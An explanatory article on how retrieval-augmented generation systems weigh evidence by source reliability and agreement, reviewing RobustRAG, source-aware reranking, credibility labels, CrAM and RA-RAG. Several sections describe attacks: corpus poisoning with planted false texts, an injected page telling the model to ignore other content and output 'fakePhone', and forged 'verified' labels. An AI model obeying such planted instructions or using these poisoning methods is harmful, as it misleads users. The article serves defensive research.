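# Judging Evidence by Source Reliability and Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

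## How retrieved documents mislead a model, and two ways to judge them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question before answering it. The model's training data stops at some date and has gaps, which the documents help to fill. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT's search mode and Perplexity all work this way. But anyone who can get a page fetched also gains some control over the answer. Researchers have therefore built systems that score how far to trust each source, or how well the documents agree, and that drop or discount evidence with poor scores.

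### From question to answer

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" First, a component called the retriever finds texts related to the question. In web search, the retriever is the search engine. In many other systems, it is a neural network that turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The retriever scores each text by its similarity to the question and keeps the highest-scoring texts, often ten of them. The system then joins an instruction, the question and these texts into one long prompt, and the answering model writes its reply from that prompt. If the texts are about Everest, the reply is "Mount Everest".

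Neither step checks for truth. The similarity score measures how close a text is to the question, so if the question is which mountain is the highest, a page claiming that it is Mount Fuji scores about as well as a page on Everest. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page blaming COVID-19 on 5G networks, which is highly relevant to the question of what causes COVID-19.

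In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built two documents for each of 250 questions. One gave the true answer in a single sentence, surrounded by eight unrelated ones. The other opened by repeating the name in the question, then gave a plausible wrong answer. The retrievers ranked the false document higher every time, and GPT-4o did worse with it than with no document. Few real pages surround their answer with that much unrelated text, so this result shows what a careful attacker can achieve and doesn't estimate how often ordinary search fails. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found a milder bias that occurs without an attacker. Eight retrievers gave higher scores to passages naming an answer the retriever's own model rated as likely, even when the passage stated a wrong relation.

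The answering model does not reliably correct for misleading documents. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of the time pairs of conflicting web pages and found that a page's relevance to the question had the most influence on which page's answer the model adopted. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question made the model more likely to adopt that page's answer, while adding scientific references had no effect or made it less likely.

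Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, counted how often false passages displace an answer the model already had. GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly with no documents. Given three false passages, it got 42 of those 74 wrong. It also missed 28 of the same 74 when given three ordinary Wikipedia passages, so the falsehoods account for perhaps a third of the 42 errors and mediocre retrieval for the rest.

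### Four ways a page can be wrong

Some false pages are honest errors. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts read the search results for 458 questions and label the disagreements among the results. One page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. Someone had probably mixed up the two dates.

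Other pages were correct when written but are now out of date. A search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage returned pages with the figures 35, 37 and 38. Outdated text caused the conflict in 62 of the 458 questions, while misinformation caused it in 5. Cattan and colleagues had picked many questions because their answers change over time, so the ratio can't be generalised to the web at large. Outdated text still does harm. In the tests of *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

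Another 230 of the 458 questions had pages that differed without any of them necessarily being false. These pages reported opposing opinions or research findings, or answered different readings of a loosely worded question. Any system that treats disagreement as a sign of falsehood will discard some good pages for these questions.

The remaining two kinds are deliberate. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement where the retriever will find it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote such texts in two parts. One part resembled the question closely enough to be retrieved, and the other led the model to the chosen answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. In one test, planting five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer on 97% of the targeted questions.

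In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction instead of a claim. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tests its defence against both attacks and illustrates the difference with a question about the best-selling phone in the US in 2023. A poisoned page gives "fakePhone" as the answer, while an injected page contains an instruction to ignore all other content and output "fakePhone". The instruction can override every legitimate page in the prompt, but it also looks odd, and Zou and colleagues cite work that detects such instructions at a high rate. A planted falsehood looks like any other claim, so to catch it a system needs information about its source or other evidence to compare it with.

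### Reliability and consistency

The two signals are source reliability and consistency. A source's reliability is the probability that its claim about a question is correct. A claim is consistent when other documents agree with it, or at least do not contradict it.

Source reliability and consistency can favor different answers. Suppose a government registry lists a woman as Danish and two social media accounts list her as Norwegian. A count of sources favors Norwegian. Now suppose the registry is right nine times in ten and each account six times in ten, that only these two answers are possible, and that the sources err independently. The registry gives odds of 9 to 1 for Danish. Each account gives odds of 3 to 2 for Norwegian, and together they give 9 to 4. The combined odds from all three sources are 4 to 1 for Danish. If each account were right three times in four, their joint odds would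 be 9 to 1 and the evidence would balance exactly. If one account had copied the other, the two should count as one source.

A language model does not do this arithmetic by default. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested almost this example on 13 open-weight models, using invented people and sources so that the models could not rely on their training. When one source contradicted another, the models mostly sided with governments over newspapers and with newspapers over individuals. When the social media claim appeared twice, under two different account names, all 13 models switched to it. Repeating it under the same name had nearly the same effect. But when both account names appeared above a single copy of the claim, the models stayed with the government. They were swayed mostly by the repeated text and hardly by the number of people behind it. Instructing the models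 to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. This is a good argument for computing reliability and agreement outside the answering model.

A reliability score can belong to a source or to a single document. Hwang and colleagues score each source before the system goes into use, based on its performance on a batch of test questions, and reuse that score for every later question. Shen and colleagues score each document at question time, by its position in the search results or by a weight such as a citation count. A source score can draw on a long record, but it misses a bad page on a good site. A document score can change from question to question, and if it comes from search rank, an attacker who pushes a page up the results also raises its score.

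### Comparing answers instead of pages

Checking whether two long web pages agree is hard, so many systems compare short answers instead. They ask the answering model the same question several times, each time showing it only one document or one source's documents, to get isolated answers. In the phone example, five pages might yield "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14", "iPhone", "fakePhone" and "fakePhone". Isolation also limits the harm from planted instructions, since one in the fourth page can corrupt only the fourth answer.

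The system still has to recognise that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two statements and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If two answers entail each other, the system can count them as one. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they answer different questions. These classifiers make mistakes. The one that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. An attacker could exploit these mistakes by choosing the wording of a planted page.

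Tests of these defences often use two measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy when nobody has planted a document, and it falls if a defence discards too many good pages. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. A system with a low attack success rate can still give wrong answers. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, an undefended model under prompt injection gave the correct answer to 5% of questions and the attacker's to 66%, which leaves at least 29% where it gave neither.

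The questions mostly come from four public sets:

- Natural Questions has real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA has questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one document.
- RealtimeQA has quiz questions about recent news.

### RobustRAG: one page, one vote

The 2024 defence of Xiang and colleagues, called RobustRAG, relies on consistency alone. In its standard setting it collects an isolated answer from each of ten pages, with the option of "I don't know" for pages that do not help. It then extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repetition within an answer earns nothing, so a page that produces "Fuji" fifty times adds one to the count. Keywords with high enough counts go back to the model, which answers the question from them without seeing any page.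 (A variant for longer texts adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, page by page, and picks the word with the largest total.)

A keyword survives if its count is at least

μ = min(α·n, β),

where n is the number of pages that yielded an answer. For short questions Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, and a keyword from one planted page alone drops out. With five answers or fewer the threshold is 1 or less, and that lone keyword gets through to the final prompt, next to the true one. So the filter is weakest on questions with few useful pages.

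RobustRAG was the first defence of its kind to come with a proof. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question, each page counts as one vote for an answer. Suppose an attacker controls two of ten pages, and the eight genuine pages split 6 to 2 for Everest. The attacker can raise the runner-up to only four votes, so Everest wins whatever the planted pages contain. If the genuine pages had split 5 to 3, the attacker could have forced a tie, and there would be no guarantee. In general, the guarantee requires the winner's lead among the genuine pages to exceed the number of planted pages.

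The procedure sorts keywords into those certain to survive, those certain to fail, and those whose survival the attacker can decide. It runs the model on every combination of keywords in the third group and takes the worst answer. If that answer is correct, the question counts as certified. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, but it requires knowing the correct answer and which pages are genuine. The procedure can therefore be used to measure a defence on a test set, but not to assure a user that a particular reply is safe.

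With the small model Mistral-7B and one planted page in ten, RobustRAG could certify its answers to 38% of RealtimeQA questions. Clean accuracy was 71%, against 69% for the same model undefended. The other correct answers had no proof, but most stayed correct under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran, where accuracy was 72%. In later tests by Shen and colleagues, RobustRAG with a version of Mistral-7B had a clean accuracy of 46% on Natural Questions, against 56% with no defence. The loss was larger on written biographies, where a list of keywords preserves little of the text.

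The harder limit is that useful genuine pages must outnumber planted ones, and irrelevant pages don't count toward that majority. Suppose that seven of ten pages are off the topic, two carry the same planted falsehood and one is correct. In a plain vote, the falsehood wins by 2 to 1. Under the keyword rule, both answers reach the final prompt, and the model may pick the false one. When five of ten pages are planted, the certified accuracy is zero. Xiang and colleagues think this limit applies to any method that works from the pages alone, and say that a human reader could do no better.

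A human reader would look at where the pages came from. Xiang and colleagues considered using such information but left it out because attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Shen and colleagues reply that a high ranking is hard to fake because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting people who game their rankings. They use rank to choose between internally consistent sets of pages. Hwang and colleagues keep the vote but weight each source, so the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. RobustRAG's vote is the case where all the weights are equal. With unequal weights, one good registry can outvote two careless accounts, so the correct answer can win without a majority of the pages if the weights are accurate. However, an attacker who gets a false page onto a highly rated source has more influence than under an equal vote.

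## Reliability set in advance by type of source

The simplest way to get weights for a weighted vote is to assign one to each type of source before any question arrives, with one number for government pages and another for blogs. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply such weights earlier, when the system is choosing which documents the model will read.

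### Source-Aware Reranking

Their system gives each document the score

score = similarity × λ,

where similarity is the retriever's usual score and λ is a fixed factor for the document's type of source.

| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
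| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose someone asks whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy. An AI-generated post written to match the question has a similarity of 0.85, and a government guideline has 0.60. The post ranks first on similarity alone. Multiplying each similarity by the source's reliability factor gives the post 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255 and the guideline 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the guideline ranks first. It would stay ahead even if its similarity fell to 0.29.

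A preference this strong could fill the prompt with trusted pages on the wrong subject. To limit this risk, the system reorders only the fifteen most similar documents when it has five places to fill. This also limits the protection, because a good page ranked sixteenth is left out however trustworthy its source.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the system on 120 health documents, including ten planted ones that made false or misleading medical claims and were labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". They used ten questions, each with five places for retrieved documents. Relevant documents rose from 24 of the 50 places to 36, which raised precision from 0.48 to 0.72. The planted documents fell from 16 places to 14, with fewer places on four questions, the same number on four and more on two.

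That is a small drop, considering that the planted documents had some of the lowest factors and were labeled correctly. One reason is that the factors also lower the scores of harmless documents from weak sources, which can move a planted one up the ranking. A planted forum post, with a factor of 0.40, ranks above an equally similar harmless page of unknown origin, with a factor of 0.35. False labels remove even this protection, since an attacker who labels an AI-generated post as peer-reviewed more than triples its score.

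The designers set the factors by their own judgement of health sources, without data. They also tried other values on four of the questions. Precision was 0.50 without factors and 0.55 when the highest and lowest factors were only 0.25 apart. It was 0.80 with both the original gap of 0.65 and a gap of 0.89. The exact values may therefore matter less than a wide gap between them, though four questions are weak evidence. The whole test is so small that a difference of two planted documents could be chance. It also covered only the ranking of documents. No model wrote answers from them, so it is unknown whether the answers would have improved.

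A larger experiment in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. They collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages. To each paragraph's relevance score, they added a credibility score based on source ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Accuracy fell in all three models, for example from 71% to 68% with Llama-3.1. Removing sources with low ratings made little difference. Llama-3.1's accuracy rose to 73% when they left the ranking unchanged and put a description of each source next to its paragraph.

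These accuracies can mislead because about 80% of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored 80%. But the methods ranked in the same order on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight. Ge and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a credible outlet may not have the paragraph that settles the claim. Turning a written description of a source into one number also loses detail.

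### Labels in the prompt

If ranking by credibility pushes out useful text, a system can instead keep the text and label how far the answering model should trust it. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. The label starts from the document's relevance and drops if the document is old. It cannot exceed the source's rating, so a recent, relevant page from a low-rated source is still labeled "low".

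Pan and colleagues tested this on 480 multiple-choice news questions for which three quarters of the articles were fake. The source ratings were perfect because they had generated the fakes themselves. The labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23% to 41% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43% to 28%. Evidently, models of that time did not automatically use the labels correctly.

Pan and colleagues then trained smaller models to use the labels. Their roughly 15,000 training examples paired labelled documents with explanations that connected the right answer to the labels. LLaMA-2-7B reached 44% after this training. A copy trained on the same questions without labels or explanations reached 38% when given labels in the test, and the untrained model reached 21%. Most of the gain came from practice at answering questions from documents. Still, the model could apply what it learned to labels that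 reflected the source, even though the training labels had reflected only relevance.

### Reducing attention to weak documents

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the language model's internal calculations. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, components called attention heads give weights to the tokens so far, and these weights control how much each one contributes to what the model computes next. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by the document's credibility, then rescales all the weights so they add up to one again.

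Before multiplying, CrAM rescales the credibility scores to run from 0 to 1. If three documents score 10, 9 and 8, their multipliers are 1, 0.5 and 0. The lowest-scored document always gets a multiplier of 0, even when it is nearly as credible as the others.

CrAM makes this change only in some heads. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with a false document in the prompt, adjusted one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. Adjusting all the heads lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions by 14.5 percentage points.

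In the main test, each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false article, and GPT-3.5 scored the credibility of all five. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in per cent.

| Model | Wikipedia only | False article added | Scores in prompt | Low scorers removed | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
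| Llama3-8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 |

Giving the models the scores did almost nothing for two of the three. Removing documents with low scores recovered more than 60% of the lost accuracy in each, and CrAM added another 1.4 to 4.1 points. Pan and colleagues had argued against removal because an imperfect rating will sometimes throw out the best page. But they compared their own trained model with untrained models that were given only the remaining documents, so their evidence cannot separate the effect of removal from the effect of training. Deng and colleagues compared the methods on the same models, and in every case removing documents worked better than labeling them with scores.

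CrAM requires altering the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models accessed over the internet. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has one version for closed models and another that changes the model's attention. It estimates documents' credibility from how well they agree with each other.

### Do newer models respond to labels?

The models in those two tests date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models respond strongly, sometimes far too strongly, to statements about a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. Kumar and Chopra also varied the note's wording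 in the five open-weight models, and found that a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and one attributed to a "verified" source overturned the most.

Reliability labels help only if attackers can't forge them. An attacker can write "verified" in a planted page, so a system that puts labels in the prompt must also stop attackers from imitating them in page text.

A document's style can also work like a label. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sound method but reported an impossible margin of error of ±0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when about ±2 would be normal. Every model spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time when shown that claim alone. In the chat, however, the impossible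 statistics added about three quarters as much influence as valid ones.

Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and concluded that this produces general scepticism instead of discernment. In their results, however, the newest models did show a little discernment. They measured a source's influence on a scale where 1 means that the model adopts the source's figure. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also discounted impossible statistics more than valid ones, but it discounted the valid ones considerably too.

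Asking a model to produce the ratings itself has helped little so far. In a preliminary experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of each document before revising its answers, and its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19. A model's ratings also don't always match how it uses sources. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it showed when choosing between conflicting claims.

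Training can narrow some of these gaps. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

### Problems with the ratings themselves

All these designs assume that accurate source ratings are available. But a source with a good reputation can still make a false claim. Media Bias/Fact Check flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in Ge and colleagues' data as unreliable. The other 70% had either an acceptable rating or none.

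A fixed rating that is right more often than not can be good enough for an average question, since the system still reads the documents. It works less well when a source's reliability depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A ranking that puts newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*. Designers could set separate ratings for each subject, or learn them from a source's record, as Hwang and colleagues do in RA-RAG by cross-checking sources.

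Obscure sources are harder to rate. Under the factors Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use, an unclassified small clinic ranks below an anonymous forum post of equal similarity. Ge and colleagues tried to make up for missing ratings by having a language model search for information about each unrated outlet and write a description. This gave no clear improvement over leaving the rating blank.

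Links can also be used to score pages that no one has rated. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can recognise authoritative sources, measures authority with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. However, PageRank measures prominence, and a popular site can be wrong. A good page that few people have found also tends to score low.

### What Iceland lost by restricting its sources

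The strictest way to use ratings set in advance is to admit only approved sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, was preparing to reopen before a referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once from live web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

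The reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from approved articles. When the articles lacked the information, the model usually generated a statement that it was missing rather than a made-up answer. Among answers that addressed the question, those from the approved articles were slightly better. Reviewers would have published 87% of them with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. Factual accuracy was about the same for both.

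Some of the lost coverage comes from outdated articles rather than from restricting sources. Editors had last updated the articles in 2013, and many of the questions concerned the debate of 2026. A maintained collection would have done better, but it would have needed regular updates.

In 35% of the web answers, a reviewer flagged at least one cited page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The figure for the approved articles was 6%, but the two can't be compared because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date. The audit therefore did not test whether the articles deserved their approval. Most flags were also one student's judgement.

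The audit also shows why a rating for a whole website can be too coarse. Vísir is a mainstream Icelandic news site that 61% of the public consider politically independent. Reviewers marked several of its pages as untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces by outside contributors. Vísir keeps these in a separate section, so a system could rate the section instead of the site. But someone would have to find and maintain such distinctions for every site on the system's list.

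A less strict policy is to ask the model to prefer good sources. The web search prompt included a list of trusted domains, and Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with and without it. Listed domains received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it. Sites off the list aren't necessarily bad, but a list in the prompt gives weaker control than a factor in the ranking formula, which applies to every document.

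Einarsson and colleagues are wary of enforcing such a list because whoever maintains it gains editorial power over what the public reads, which is awkward for a publicly funded service during a referendum. They suggest letting users choose which sites a search can use, or having an independent body label sources. They also propose adding Evrópuvefur's own articles to its web search, because reviewers had noticed several web answers that cited a weaker page when a better Evrópuvefur article existed.

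## RA-RAG: scoring sources by cross-checking them

Someone has to supply fixed ratings, and for small or obscure sources usually nobody has. Hwang and colleagues instead estimate ratings from the sources' own documents. Their system, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), puts the same test questions to every source, takes a vote on each question, and scores each source by how often its answer matched the winning one, so nobody has to know the correct answers. Hwang and colleagues released the work as a preprint in October 2024 and presented it at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in November 2025.

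A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so reliable sources agree more often than unreliable ones, which mostly make different mistakes. But RA-RAG needs the correct answers to estimate each source's reliability, and it needs those estimates to find the correct answers. It therefore starts by treating every source as equally reliable, then improves its estimates of the answers and of the sources' reliability in turn.

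### The estimation loop

Before the system goes into use, it runs these steps:

1. For each test question, the retriever searches each source's documents separately, and the answering model gives an isolated answer for that source or replies "I don't know".
2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. On each question, the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight wins.
3. Each source gets a score w, the share of its answers that match the winners. Questions on which it had no answer don't count.
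4. The score becomes a new weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The sources vote again with these weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the results settle.

An invented example shows the effect of the repetition. Five sources answer four questions, and a dash means "I don't know". The correct answers, which the system is not given, are Paris, 1912, Bach and Oslo.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | First score | First weight | Final score | Final weight |
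|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris | 1912 | Bach | Oslo | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| B | Paris | 1912 | Bach | – | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| C | Paris | 1915 | Haydn | – | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| D | Lyon | 1908 | Handel | Bergen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| E | Nice | 1912 | Liszt | Bergen | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first vote, the correct answer wins on the first three questions, but on the fourth, Bergen beats the correct answer, Oslo, by 2 to 1. Source A therefore loses a point for its correct answer, and D and E each gain one for their shared error. Even so, A has matched the winner on three of the four questions, and D on only one. In the second vote, Oslo wins with a weight of 2.75 against Bergen's 0.25 + 1.50 = 1.75. A's score then rises, D's and E's fall, and a third vote gives the same winners. D ends with a negative weight, so its support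 counts against an answer.

The method depends on sources making their mistakes independently, because it never checks their answers against the outside world. If C and E had both repeated D's four answers, those three sources would have won every vote from the start, and A and B would have finished with scores of zero.

Besides the source's honesty, the score also reflects whether the retriever found the right page at that source and whether the model read it correctly. An accurate archive of badly scanned documents could therefore score below an easy-to-read website with more errors. This is arguably the right thing to measure when choosing which answers to trust, since the system can only use what it can read. But because the score depends on the answering model, an operator who changes that model should run the estimation again.

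### Where the loop comes from

Crowdsourcing companies face the same problem. They pay large numbers of people a cent or so to label an image or judge a sentence, and they have no answer key to tell careful workers from those who click at random. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, proposed the loop that RA-RAG uses, with workers in place of sources and labels in place of answers. They trace the problem back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who estimated a table of error rates for each observer together with the true labels.

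Database and web researchers ran into the same problem. Online bookshops disagreed about who wrote *Rapid Contextual Design*, with one listing Karen Holtzblatt alone and another listing her with two co-authors. Yin, Han and Yu (2007) named the problem "truth discovery" in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*, and a body of research grew up under that name. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) defines the field as combining conflicting information by estimating how reliable each source is. According to *SmartMTD* (2017), a paper on facts with more than one true value, most methods alternate between estimating which claims are true from the reliability of their sources and estimating how reliable the sources are from the truth of their claims.

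Those methods mostly took a table as input, with one row per source and one column per fact. A language model can now fill in such a table from prose by reading each source's documents and giving a short answer. RA-RAG combines this step with a voting rule that was already ten years old.

### Turning a score into a weight

Weighted majority voting needs a rule for how much more a good source should count than a mediocre one. Li and Yu start from a simple model. There are L possible labels, a worker picks the right one with probability w, and a worker who errs is equally likely to pick any of the L − 1 wrong ones. If all labels are equally common and somebody knew every w, the best possible weight would be

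ln[(L − 1)w / (1 − w)].

With two labels, this weight is the logarithm of the worker's odds of being right. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the weighted vote is the same calculation that combined the government registry and the two social media accounts earlier.

In practice w is only an estimate, and the logarithmic weight changes sharply when that estimate is near 0 or 1. Source B in the table matched the winner on all three questions it answered. Those three matches would give it an infinite logarithmic weight, so it would decide every question it answered, regardless of the other sources. Li and Yu derived an upper bound on the vote's error rate and found that weights proportional to Lw − 1 minimize the bound, apart from a minor term. This formula is a linear approximation to the logarithm around w = 1/L, the accuracy of pure guessing. Both formulas give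 zero weight to a source that guesses and negative weight to one that does worse. The linear weights stay moderate when w is near 0 or 1, so a source that matches the winner by luck distorts the vote less.

RA-RAG replaces L, the number of possible labels, with N, the number of sources. The substitution is natural because an open question has no list of possible answers, but N sources can give at most N different ones. However, it also means that adding sources that have no information on the question can change which answer wins. If the registry (0.9) and the two accounts (0.6 each) from the earlier example are the only sources, the registry's weight is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and the accounts have 0.8 each, or 1.6 together, so the registry wins narrowly. Adding six sources that have no information on the question raises N to 9. The registry's weight is then 7.1 and the accounts have 4.4 each,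 or 8.8 together, so the accounts win.

The correct result depends on how errors are distributed. If there are nine equally plausible answers, two accounts would seldom give the same wrong one by chance, and the exact formula favours the accounts by 2 to 1. If only two answers are plausible, their agreement is weaker evidence, and the odds should favour the registry by 4 to 1. RA-RAG's use of N assumes that wrong answers spread out more widely as the number of sources grows. That assumption suits a question about an obscure date better than one about which of two teams won a match.

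When N is very large, the "− 1" has little effect and the weights are nearly proportional to the scores. A source that is right 30% of the time then has about a third of the influence of one that is right 90% of the time, so three bad sources that happen to agree can match one good one. A large system therefore can't rely on the weights alone to keep bad sources from affecting its answers.

### Answering a user's question

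Once the weights exist, RA-RAG uses them on every question. It again collects a separate answer from each source. A language model that finds nothing relevant in the documents may still answer from memory or by guessing, so RA-RAG then checks each answer against the documents it is meant to come from and changes it to "I don't know" if they don't support it.

Without this filter, an invented answer would carry the weight of the source the model attributed it to. This would do the most harm when the best source has no page on the question, because the model's guess would then enter the vote with the largest weight. During estimation, the method would also credit or blame sources for claims they never made.

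The next step groups answers that mean the same thing. Grouping mistakes split the vote on the user's question and, in the estimation phase, lower the score of a source that phrases its answers unusually.

Grouping also shows that RA-RAG, like most of the older methods, assumes every question has exactly one true answer. *SmartMTD* criticises the older methods for this assumption. If the question is who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, one source might name Marie Curie and another Henri Becquerel. Both shared the prize, but RA-RAG treats the two names as competing answers, so the source whose answer loses looks less reliable than it is. An operator can reduce this error by choosing test questions with a single answer, but users will also ask questions that have several.

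Asking every source about every question would be slow, so RA-RAG consults only a few. It starts with the most reliable sources, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once it has answers from a fixed number of sources, κ (kappa). The relevance check is needed because if a system simply asked the top five sources, several would often have no page on the subject.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the vote with a question about *Shameless* and a set of six sources. A source with an estimated reliability of 0.89 gives one answer, and two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give another. The two would win an equal vote. With N = 6, their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, while the reliable source has a weight of 4.34, so its answer wins by almost three to one. It would also have won on the raw scores, by 0.89 to 0.58, so the rescaling only widens the margin in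 this case.

### The benchmark

Testing a system that estimates reliability requires knowing the sources' true reliabilities, and nobody knows these for real websites. Hwang and colleagues therefore built artificial sources. They took 1,600 questions from each of several public question sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and used 200 to estimate reliability and the other 1,400 for testing. Each source has documents on about 60% of the questions, a figure they call its coverage. A source with a reliability of 0.9 has the correct fact for about 90% of the questions it covers and a false one for the rest.

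The experimenters set the sources' reliabilities in two ways. In the first, reliability varies continuously from source to source, following a bell-like curve called a beta distribution. In the second, each source is either mostly right or mostly false. The second is the harsher test because the experimenters can increase the number of mostly false sources until these far outnumber the others.

Two hundred questions are enough for a usable estimate of a source's reliability. At 60% coverage, a source answers about 120 of them. If its true reliability is 0.9 and the vote selects the correct answers, the standard error of its score is about 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for a source that is right half the time. Errors of this size will not change the ranking of two sources at 0.9 and 0.3, but they can easily reverse the ranking of two at 0.85 and 0.90.

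### Results with nine sources

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with nine sources. The answering model was Llama3-8B, a small model that Meta released in April 2024.

| Mostly false sources | RA-RAG | Equal voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.737 | 0.740 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.558 | 0.327 |

Weighting the votes doesn't measurably help when only one source is bad, because the other sources already outvote it. The difference of 0.003 is about four questions in 1,400, well within chance. When seven of the nine sources are mostly false, RA-RAG answers about 320 more of the 1,400 questions correctly than equal voting does. RobustRAG also counts votes equally, so it would have the same problem when most sources are unreliable.

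Li and Yu's analysis helps explain why the loop works in the second case, even though its first round is an equal vote dominated by bad sources. They show that, with enough voters, an equal vote almost always finds the right label if the voters' average accuracy is above 1/L. That threshold is 50% with two possible answers but only 10% with ten, because the errors spread over nine wrong answers while the correct votes all land on one. Nine sources are not many, but if the seven bad ones scatter their errors, the two good ones will win some of the first votes. Those wins raise their weights, which helps them win more. If the seven had shared the same falsehoods, the loop would have given them the highest scores.

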